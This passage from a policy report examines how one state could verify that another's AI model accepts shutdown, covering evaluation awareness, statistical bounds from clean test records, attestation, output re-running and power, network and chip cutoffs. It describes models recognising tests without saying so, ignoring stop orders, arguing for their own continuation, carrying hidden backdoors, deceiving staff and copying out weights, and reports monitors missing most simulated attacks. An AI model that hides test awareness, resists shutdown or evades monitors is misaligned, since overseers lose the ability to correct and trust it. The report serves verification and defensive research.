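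The newest models rarely voice awareness of being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control robots, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did so at rates at or near zero under every labelling method used. Across all the models tested, the rate on dangerous tasks was between 13% and 16%. The three models may not have noticed the test, or they may have noticed and not mentioned it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model voiced awareness less often than its predecessor, but that further analysis suggested it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

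An inspecting state could not correct for this by measuring a model's awareness of being tested and adjusting the results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it and found that the scores were barely correlated. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

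Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and the results from ShutdownMod are somewhat encouraging. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Adding a stop order to real programming sessions from SWE-chat raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.79, but ordinary transcripts from real use scored 0.81 with the same judges. Realism is harder to achieve in more serious situations. The UK's AI Security Institute noted in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody has yet given to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test. A model ordered to shut down a national defence system in a crisis could suspect one for the same reason.

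### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every trial. If each trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Gemini's 1,000 episodes without a failure under the clarified instructions are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million would take about three million.

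A failure rate of one in 1,000 can be unsafe because a host state may be running many copies. If 1,000 copies each receive a stop order, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of ignoring it, the chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To be confident of a 95% chance that all 1,000 stop, inspectors would need nearly 60,000 trials without a failure.

Real trials are seldom independent. Grok 4.6 passed all 3,000 of its signed trials on SWE-bench, but these were 60 trials on each of 50 tasks. If trials on the same task tended to turn out alike, the 3,000 would be equivalent to fewer independent trials. In the extreme case they would be equivalent to 50, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6%. Biyani and colleagues warn that finding no failures does not show that the risk is zero.

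Even a correct bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. Grok 4.6 failed 0.43% of trials with signed orders on Terminal-Bench, four times the bound one would calculate from its SWE-bench trials, where it had no failures. With unsigned orders it failed 7.3% of trials, about 73 times the bound. The timing of the order can matter just as much. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 failed 21.6% of the time when the order came in the first tenth of the recording and 2.9% when it came in the last tenth. Inspectors who always gave the order near the end would have badly underestimated the risk. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

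Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. Suppose a model always stops when it recognises a test but ignores half of the orders it takes to be real. If it recognises all 3,000 trials as tests, its record will be clean and the calculation will give a bound of 0.1%, although the failure rate in use is 50%. Only the trials that the model takes to be real provide evidence about how it responds to real orders. If there were 30 of these among the 3,000, a clean record would support a bound of about 10% for real orders. An inspecting state cannot reliably count these trials, since models often recognise a test without saying so.

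The host state can also prepare the model before a test, because training can move the trait being measured in either direction. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models trained on written examples of an AI arguing for its own continued operation did so more themselves in a separate set of 36 simulated conversations. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries to do the reverse, shifting a small model's answers towards accepting shutdown without changing its answers on other subjects.

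An honest host state would have good reason to train its model to accept shutdown, so evidence of such training is not a sign of cheating. But more trials would not show whether the model had learned to accept shutdown in general, or reveal a hidden trigger. The 3/n rule, which puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n trials without a failure, assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the orders the model will later receive. A host state that knows the test can make sure that the later orders differ from the tested ones.

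A failed shutdown test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a host state has no reason to prepare its model to ignore a genuine stop order in front of inspectors. Even one clear refusal would count against the claim that the model accepts shutdown.

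## Methods for checking another state's model

Suppose the host state invites inspectors to test its model, and the model stops every time they order it to. Before the inspecting state can rely on that result, it has to establish four more things:

1. The weights that the inspectors tested are the ones the host state uses.
2. Nobody changes the weights afterwards.
3. The software around the model, including its standing instructions, does not alter its response to a stop order.
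4. The tests resemble the conditions in which a real order would arrive.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think protected chips could help one country evaluate another's model by confirming that inspectors have the right model and by keeping both sides' secrets. Today's chips, however, may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They are less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of evaluating models is young and important properties may remain impossible to test even after engineers solve the security problems.

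### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string, so it works as a fingerprint. Before a test, the host state can give inspectors the fingerprint of its model's weights without revealing the weights. Inspectors can then check whether it matches the fingerprint of the file they are testing, or of a file they find on a later visit.

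Hashing is a mature technique that takes little computing power. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests that rival states could give an independent body hashes, or digital fingerprints, of every model version saved during training. They would also submit hashes of "scaffolds", the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools.

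A fingerprint identifies a file, but inspectors cannot tell from it which file the chips have loaded. The fingerprint also changes when operators legitimately modify the file. For example, they often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which produces a new fingerprint even if the model behaves much as it did before.

### Attestation from protected hardware

Attestation connects the fingerprint to a running machine. The maker of a protected chip publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the full list of fingerprints. The inspector checks the signature and compares the list with the fingerprints of software the inspector has already examined. The signed list must also include a random number the inspector has just sent,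 so the host cannot reuse an old list. The chip also encrypts its memory, which should stop the machine's owner from reading it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tie a test result to a particular model. The developer sends encrypted weights to a protected machine, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The machine fingerprints everything, runs the test and signs a statement linking the fingerprints to the score. When the model goes into service, another protected machine loads it only if its fingerprint matches the tested one, and signs each answer. A compressed version can get its own signed statement linking it to the original, but it may behave differently. In the paper's trials, a compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and an uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed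 in how much text the model could take in. A shutdown failure rate of one in 1,000 could easily change by a larger proportion, so inspectors should test the exact version in service.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) cost $5.80 in the protected machine, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer hardware has removed most of the penalty for protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, protection slowed inference by 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%. Poor configurations lost 30% to 40% of performance. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company and assumed the chips were secure. A survey,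 *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Model size is a harder limit. Each B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the eight together hold roughly 1.5 terabytes, while the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting by the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes current protected computing as typically impractical for these models.

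A rival state would worry more about whom it has to trust. The guarantee fails if the chip's maker and the machine's operator collude, and the state being checked can put pressure on companies in its own territory. The operator also has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device inserted between a machine's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are better protected because an attacker has to reach the hardware, but in this case the suspected attacker employs the guards. Schemes such as *PAL\*M* (2026), which attests to properties of generative models, leave physical attacks out of scope.

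### Re-running a sample of outputs

An inspecting state that distrusts the host's chips could check the outputs instead. The host logs the model's inputs and outputs, and the inspecting state runs a random sample of the inputs through a trusted copy of the declared model. If the host used that model, the new outputs should agree with the logged ones.

Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt rarely agree exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on what else the chip is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through one model produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always took its top-scoring token. Forcing a fixed order would remove the differences, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that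 it would also sacrifice the parallel processing that makes graphics chips fast.

Karvonen and colleagues tolerate the rounding and measure how far each token departs from what the trusted copy would have chosen. A model gives every possible next token a score, s. The software adds a random number, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the highest total. If both sides generate their random numbers from the same starting value, or seed, the verifier can recompute the totals:

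gap = (s + T × g) for the verifier's top token − (s + T × g) for the logged token

Suppose the recomputed totals are 7.1 for "stop", 7.0 for "halt" and 3.0 for "continue". If the log contains "stop", the gap from the highest total is zero. "Halt" gives a gap of 0.1, which rounding could explain, but "continue" gives 4.1. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest runs produce on different equipment.

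With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost always detected a model compressed to four bits per weight within 300 tokens, while subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from several kinds of chip, the wider range of normal results made the smallest changes undetectable in one of the three models. The host does no extra work, and re-reading a finished output is often three to five times faster than generating it.

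These tests covered compression, wrong settings and software bugs. None involved a copy retrained to treat stop orders differently, which is what an inspecting state would most want to catch. Such a copy might produce nearly the same tokens as the declared model on all other work, and matching tokens give no evidence of a change. The team's second method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal activity, and it identified four-bit compression from two tokens. But the host has to supply the snapshots, and it could fake them by running the declared model alongside the one it really uses. Running both would defeat the purpose for a company trying to save money on computing, but a state with something to hide might accept the extra computing.

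The host could also leave entries out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that fingerprints all traffic on a data center's outside connections. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints and later demands the data behind a random selection of them. If a share p of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so 3,200 checks detect 0.1% misreporting 96% of the time, however much traffic there is. A lie about shutdown could involve a much smaller share of the records, and if one in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks detect it only about 0.3% of the time. The device exists only as a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

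Zero-knowledge proofs would let the host prove that a given output came from a given model while keeping the weights secret, so neither side would need to trust a chip. They are still very slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about nine days for a 300-token answer. The proofs have been getting faster, and *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for leading models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years.

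### Testing where neither side's secrets leak

An inspecting state needs a model's weights to re-run its outputs, but the host state will not give them to a rival. The inspecting state also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a host that knows them can train the model to pass. Both sides therefore need a place to run the tests without revealing the weights to the inspector or the questions to the host.

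In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used a protected machine for this purpose. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party rents the protected machine and starts it with agreed software. This party can turn the machine off but gets no other privilege.
2. Both parties request the signed report and check it.
3. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list that cannot send data out.
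4. Each party reviews and approves what the other submitted.
5. The machine runs the test and releases the agreed results.

In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and answered questions from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, an institute for AI verification, judged the answers. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia blog post, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. An earlier trial in 2024, with Britain's AI safety institute and Anthropic, used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

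Google's role in the pilot would trouble a rival state, because the company built the model, ran the cloud service and supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI accepted this arrangement even though some of Google's code was proprietary and it could not inspect all of it. The pilot also used only single prompts about harmful content, whereas a shutdown test needs a model that is using tools on a long task. Despite these limits, a protected machine like the pilot's could keep signed stop orders from giving the host advance notice of a test. The host could place a signing key inside the machine, and inspectors could use it there without the host seeing when.

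The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the pilot, to research evaluations that keep models, data and questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. An article in Lawfare argues that this approach would suit a treaty between the United States and China better than human inspection, because inspectors remember what they see, while both sides can check whether a program retains the information.

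That argument depends on both sides trusting the machine that runs the program, which Cankaya's working draft assumes they never will. It notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft proposes a sealed room at the host's site with no network connection. The inspecting state sends in its choice of records over a link that can physically carry signals only one way. The host supplies the underlying data, and each state's own computers check it against the fingerprints and re-run the computation. A result leaves the room only if the two sets of computers agree. Simple glass splitters copy the outgoing light signal so that the host can see everything the inspecting state receives. A machine could still leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would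 have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

Nobody has built such a system, but Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order". Harack and colleagues include such a facility in one of their proposed schemes, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list small trusted clusters among the infrastructure that their layered inspection scheme still lacks.

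### Surrounding software and realistic tests

A model in service receives standing instructions, documents and messages from other programs. A test of the weights alone would not show whether one of those programs could discard a stop order before the model sees it, or whether another could end the session whatever the model replies.

Attestation can cover the fixed part of this software, including a file of standing instructions if the host adds its fingerprint to the list. It cannot cover text that isn't known in advance and arrives while the model works, so inspectors would need the logs for that. The logs could also make the tests more realistic. Inside a jointly trusted facility, inspectors could pick real sessions at random, insert a stop order and see what the model does. Biyani and colleagues did this with recordings of AI agents at work. A host state might allow this for office work,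 but it would be much less willing to load the records of its air defences, which matter most to a rival.

### Why an inspection shows only one day

*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that evaluation results stop being valid once someone modifies the model. The easiest way to change whether a model accepts shutdown is to edit its instructions, which requires no training. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got Gemini to comply every time just by rewriting its instructions, and a host could undo that by deleting a few sentences.

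Loading different weights is also quick. Schnabl and colleagues needed at most two minutes to copy their small model into the protected machine. A large model takes longer, but an operator has to load it after any restart, so the delay would not look suspicious.

Cullen and colleagues used further training to make small models less likely to delay their own shutdown, and a host could use it to make a model more likely to do so. Further training takes far less computing than building a model because it starts from a finished one. It changes the model's fingerprint, so inspectors can detect it if they can see the fingerprint of the version in service.

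Activation steering is harder to detect than a change to the weights, because it adjusts a model's internal activity while the model runs. The fingerprint of the weights would stay the same, and a random sample of ordinary outputs might look normal, so inspectors would have to notice a change in the software running the model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* used this method on answers about shutdown, but the model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models.

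Continuous attestation would help more than frequent visits. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that signs outputs so that others can attribute them to particular weights. If every answer from a declared site carried such a signature, inspectors would know when the host had switched models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that could also check updates. It recomputes sampled pieces of a training run inside protected hardware, allowing for small numerical differences, and can confirm that the host performed the training it declared. Inspectors would still have to repeat the shutdown tests on each new version to learn how the training had changed the model's behaviour.

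### Reading the model's internal states

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. If inspectors could find the internal pattern that makes a model obey or resist, they would not have to wait for it to misbehave, and it would matter less whether the model recognised a test.

Current results do not support using a model's internal activity to check whether it would resist shutdown. For example, Heidari and colleagues' detector for test-like prompts poorly predicted what the models went on to write. A detector for resistance to shutdown would be harder to validate, because researchers would need genuine examples of resistance to compare it against, ideally from the same model. The steering experiment is more encouraging because it shows that researchers can find internal activity linked to answers about shutdown, but changing a small model's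 answers is still far from predicting how a large one will act in a crisis.

A dishonest host could try to plant a backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, which a full reading of the weights may not reveal. Access is another obstacle because, as Trask and colleagues note, evaluators who probe internal activity often need the weights themselves. A jointly trusted facility might run the probes and release only a summary, but the Google pilot did not try this.

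Internal activity is good evidence of which model is running, as the two-token result in *DiFR* shows, but poor evidence of what the model would do. For now it can only supplement behavioural tests. Inspectors could use a worrying reading to decide where to test harder, but they should not test less because of a reassuring one.

### The model-level claim against the four tests

*Observation from outside* is partly met. An inspecting state could use attestation or re-running to identify the model at a declared site without taking the host's word, though it would have to trust a chip maker or a facility that does not exist yet. It could observe whether the model accepts shutdown, but only in trials.

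The requirement to cover every copy is not met. A fingerprint lets inspectors recognise a copy they have found but does not help them find others, and Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared computing outside the scope of their device.

Inspections alone do not meet the criterion that a safeguard be slow or conspicuous to reverse, because the host can change the model's instructions or weights within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Continuous attestation of both the weights and the surrounding software would make most changes at declared sites conspicuous, but not slow.

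The strongest result concerns the protection of secrets. The 2026 pilot hid a commercial model's weights from an outside body, and that body's questions from the model's owner, with little extra computing. The result is less certain between rival states, because whoever controls the building can attack the chips, and a realistic test would need the host's military instructions and records as well as its model's weights.

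## How power, network and chip cutoffs work

An inspecting state might prefer evidence about cutoffs to evidence about the model, because the host state can change its model's instructions within minutes of an inspection, while a circuit breaker stops a chip whatever model it is running. But a data center has many switches, controlled by different people, and some of the switches don't stop the chips.

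### Who can act

The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It arranges the possible responses in six steps, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
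| 2 | Disconnect the network voluntarily or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry the site's traffic, operator of the building | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
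| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Companies have built versions of the first three rungs. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor at OpenAI reads the reasoning that agents write down and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs.

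Power, network and chip cutoffs depend on somebody noticing the problem, and monitoring is still unreliable. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

Cutting the power matters when higher-level controls have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system is using the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing staff and sending them false data.

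Multiplying the failure rates of separate cutoffs is misleading when one event can disable several of them. If five cutoffs each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. But if one stolen administrator's login could disable all five, they would fail together as often as somebody stole that login.

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm falsified logs. The original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines. Colgan and colleagues think a power cutoff would be most useful in a middling case like this, where the system is moderately dangerous and authorities can identify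 the hardware. Even then, they conclude, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and would realistically have to go through the courts. They add that a cutoff is unlikely to work if the agent can restart elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

The legal obstacles are specific to the United States. A government that owns its utilities and data centers might order a cutoff sooner, but its engineers would have to work with the same kind of wiring.

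*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a switch and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the model's developer. At each level, from chips and buildings to networks and software, the owner may have both narrow and blunt options, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data center. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

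A proposed US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, DW reports. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. An inspecting state could make the same criticism if a host state showed it a chain of command but didn't name the person who opens each breaker.

### From the grid to the chip

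Electricity reaches an AI chip through a chain of equipment:

1. Transformers lower the voltage of grid power, and switchgear (cabinets of large circuit breakers) divides it among the parts of the site.
2. A transfer switch connects the equipment either to the grid or to on-site generators, which usually burn diesel.
3. An uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with control electronics, covers the gap while the transfer switch changes from one source to the other.
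4. Distribution panels carry the power to the racks, the tall frames that hold the computers.
5. Power supplies in each rack convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

If the utility opens the breaker that feeds the site, the batteries take over within milliseconds and the chips keep running. The batteries usually last for several minutes, and the generators typically start in about ten seconds and can carry the load within a minute or so. The site can then run for as long as it has fuel. Many sites store enough for a day or two, and trucks can bring more. A shutdown order that opens only the grid connection affects the equipment in the same way as a power failure, and engineers design data centers to keep running through those. Colgan and colleagues note that backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

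The switch that stops the chips has to be between them and the batteries. Opening the breaker at the output of the uninterruptible power supply cuts off everything beyond it, and opening the breaker for one rack cuts off only that rack. Either way, the chips stop in well under a second, because their power supplies store only enough energy for a few hundredths of a second. Many server rooms also have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires and electrical accidents, that cuts power to the whole room. Some newer racks contain their own batteries, so the switch has to come after those too.

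Staff can often open breakers remotely through the software that runs the building. A model with access to that software might close a breaker again or make a closed one appear open. The infrastructure-level claim is supposed to hold whatever the model does, so the best support for it is a breaker that a person can open by hand and padlock open.

Some sites barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. One off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators instead. A utility can't cut the power at a site like that, so a cutoff depends on the site's own staff.

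A sudden disconnection can also affect other electricity users. 404 Media reported that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data center disconnected from the regional grid.

Cutting power clears a chip's working memory but leaves the model's weights on the site's storage drives. Once someone restores power, the machines can load the model again.

### Network links

A large data center usually has several fiber lines from different companies as backup, often entering the building at different points. Its operator can disable all of them within seconds by shutting down the routers at the edge of the site, or more slowly by unplugging the cables. Outsiders have a harder task because they have to reach every company that carries the site's traffic, and they could miss a satellite terminal or a private line to another of the host state's sites.

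The speed of a cutoff matters because an agent might copy the weights out before anyone disconnects the site. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. A rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, might therefore be too slow to stop the transfer, even if the monitor raised the alarm as soon as copying began.

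A model that has lost its outside connections can no longer send its weights away or answer distant users, but it keeps computing. It can finish tasks it has already received, analyse data stored in the building, and write and run software. It can also control any equipment on the same internal network, which at a military site might include sensors or weapons. It can try to persuade the staff to reconnect it. Programs it started on outside computers before the disconnection will keep running.

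Cutting the network between machines inside a site stops the largest models, even if every chip still has power. These models don't fit on one machine, so their chips exchange intermediate results for every token the model produces. The cutoff need not affect other customers in the building, but it does not stop a model small enough to run on one machine.

### Chips that stop without permission

Breakers and cables only work as cutoffs for people who can reach them, so they can't be used to stop a chip in an unknown building. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is physically shielded and has no internet connection. Chip-level designs therefore use a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

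*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" for the chips used in AI data centers. A security module on each chip would stop the chip from working without a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The idea has commercial precedents, and leading chips already have many of the necessary features, but companies did not generally design those features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

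*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar scheme proposed by RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. This would severely hinder training a large model, but it might not stop inference. A site with 100,000 such chips would still have the combined computing performance of 1,000 full-speed chips, though a model spread over so many slow chips would respond slowly. A complete halt is much better for stopping a system that already exists.

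#### Licences in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of chip licensing that can be added by updating firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, without new hardware. Each licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it permits, the identity of the intended chip and a serial number. A regulator signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature and that the licence is meant for it, and accepts only a serial number higher than any it has used before, so the owner can't reuse a licence. It then counts down the permitted cycles and halts at zero until it has another valid licence.

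Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At two billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, it lasts 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences today, a chip that began a new one this morning would run for almost six more days. Because an inspecting state needs every chip to stop, it should count on the full length of a licence rather than the average time remaining:

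time until the last chip stops = length of one licence × (1 + number of unused licences stored)

With three spare licences, the chip would run for about 23 days. Petrie suggests storing several licences so that legitimate users avoid interruptions, but warns that owners could stockpile them. To limit this, the regulator could require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

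A chip with no internet connection can still be licensed, because its owner can give the chip's identity to the regulator and bring back a licence. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. The design would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

#### Off-switches throughout the chip

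Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across the chip so that no single part is worth attacking. It adds thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block works as follows:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authoriser.
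3. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits, and raises its allowance.
5. It subtracts one for every operation and halts its part of the chip at zero.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, under 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The chip holds only the public key, so taking it apart would not help an attacker forge a licence.

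Nobody has built this into an AI chip. It would require a new generation of chips, and older ones would take years to go out of use. Petrie also mainly considers an adversary weaker than a rival government, a secret project with about $1 billion. He treats a state with physical access to the chips as the more ambitious case. A host state that designs or manufactures its own chips could leave a way around the blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips, which the host state would have to allow.

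#### Flexible guarantees

The licences in the designs above switch a chip on or off. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which could enforce more detailed rules. A second processor, in an enclosure that detects tampering, checks whether the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip comply with the rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without ruining the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

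In principle, such a chip could stop one forbidden kind of computation and let the rest continue. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think its most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. Ansari classes it as needing further research and development, and notes that the chip's proposers expect strong physical security to take several years.

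#### Who holds the key

Whoever signs a chip's licences can stop the chip by refusing to renew its licences. If the host state holds the only signing key, a rival has no way to enforce a stop, but if the inspecting state holds it, that state can turn off the host's AI whenever it likes. As a compromise, several governments can share the keys. When a licence needs signatures from m of n governments, the chips stop only if at least n − m + 1 refuse to sign. If two governments must both sign, either can stop the chips alone. If three of five must sign, it takes three refusals.

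Ansari calls this kind of shared control speculative, with no prototype and open questions about how to manage the keys and what happens when one government does not respond. Someone who stole a key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to sign.

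Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that on-chip controls would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users at home and abroad fear that Washington could shut down their computing on its own authority. China has objected to foreign-controlled switches in chips for similar reasons. Both objections are to one government holding the key, so they have less force against a key shared with the host state, though the host might still refuse to give a rival any veto over its military computers.

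### What a coordinated halt would need

Cutoffs are useful only if governments know where the chips are and can keep others from replacing them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that governments could jointly use to halt or restrict AI. They grade a measure's technological readiness as high if it faces no technological hurdles, medium if it needs significant effort, and low if it lacks even a working prototype. A high grade does not mean any government has adopted the measure.

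| Purpose | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting and continuously monitoring data centers | Concentrating chips in declared sites | Chips that report their own location |
| Controlling chip production | Watching for new factories; verifiably closing factories | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the agreed controls |
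| Monitoring computing | Limits on training computation; controls at the data center | Thresholds for dangerous abilities; deciding which sites to monitor; chips that can only do inference | Controls in chips, in software or on consumer computers |
| Monitoring developers | Required reports; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
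| Limiting the spread of models | Controlled access; limits on publishing weights | Protecting weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware or resist retraining |
| Restricting research | Tracking researchers; rules that bar models from helping with it | Banning and monitoring some research | None listed |

Barnett and colleagues also distinguish between restricting training, inference and further training of finished models. A ban on large training runs would not stop a model that already exists, so a shutdown promise depends mainly on controlling inference. They rate controls at the data center, such as switches that turn off its chips, as high in readiness, and controls built into the chips as low. Most of the plans for halting AI that they examine depend on at least some measures with low readiness.

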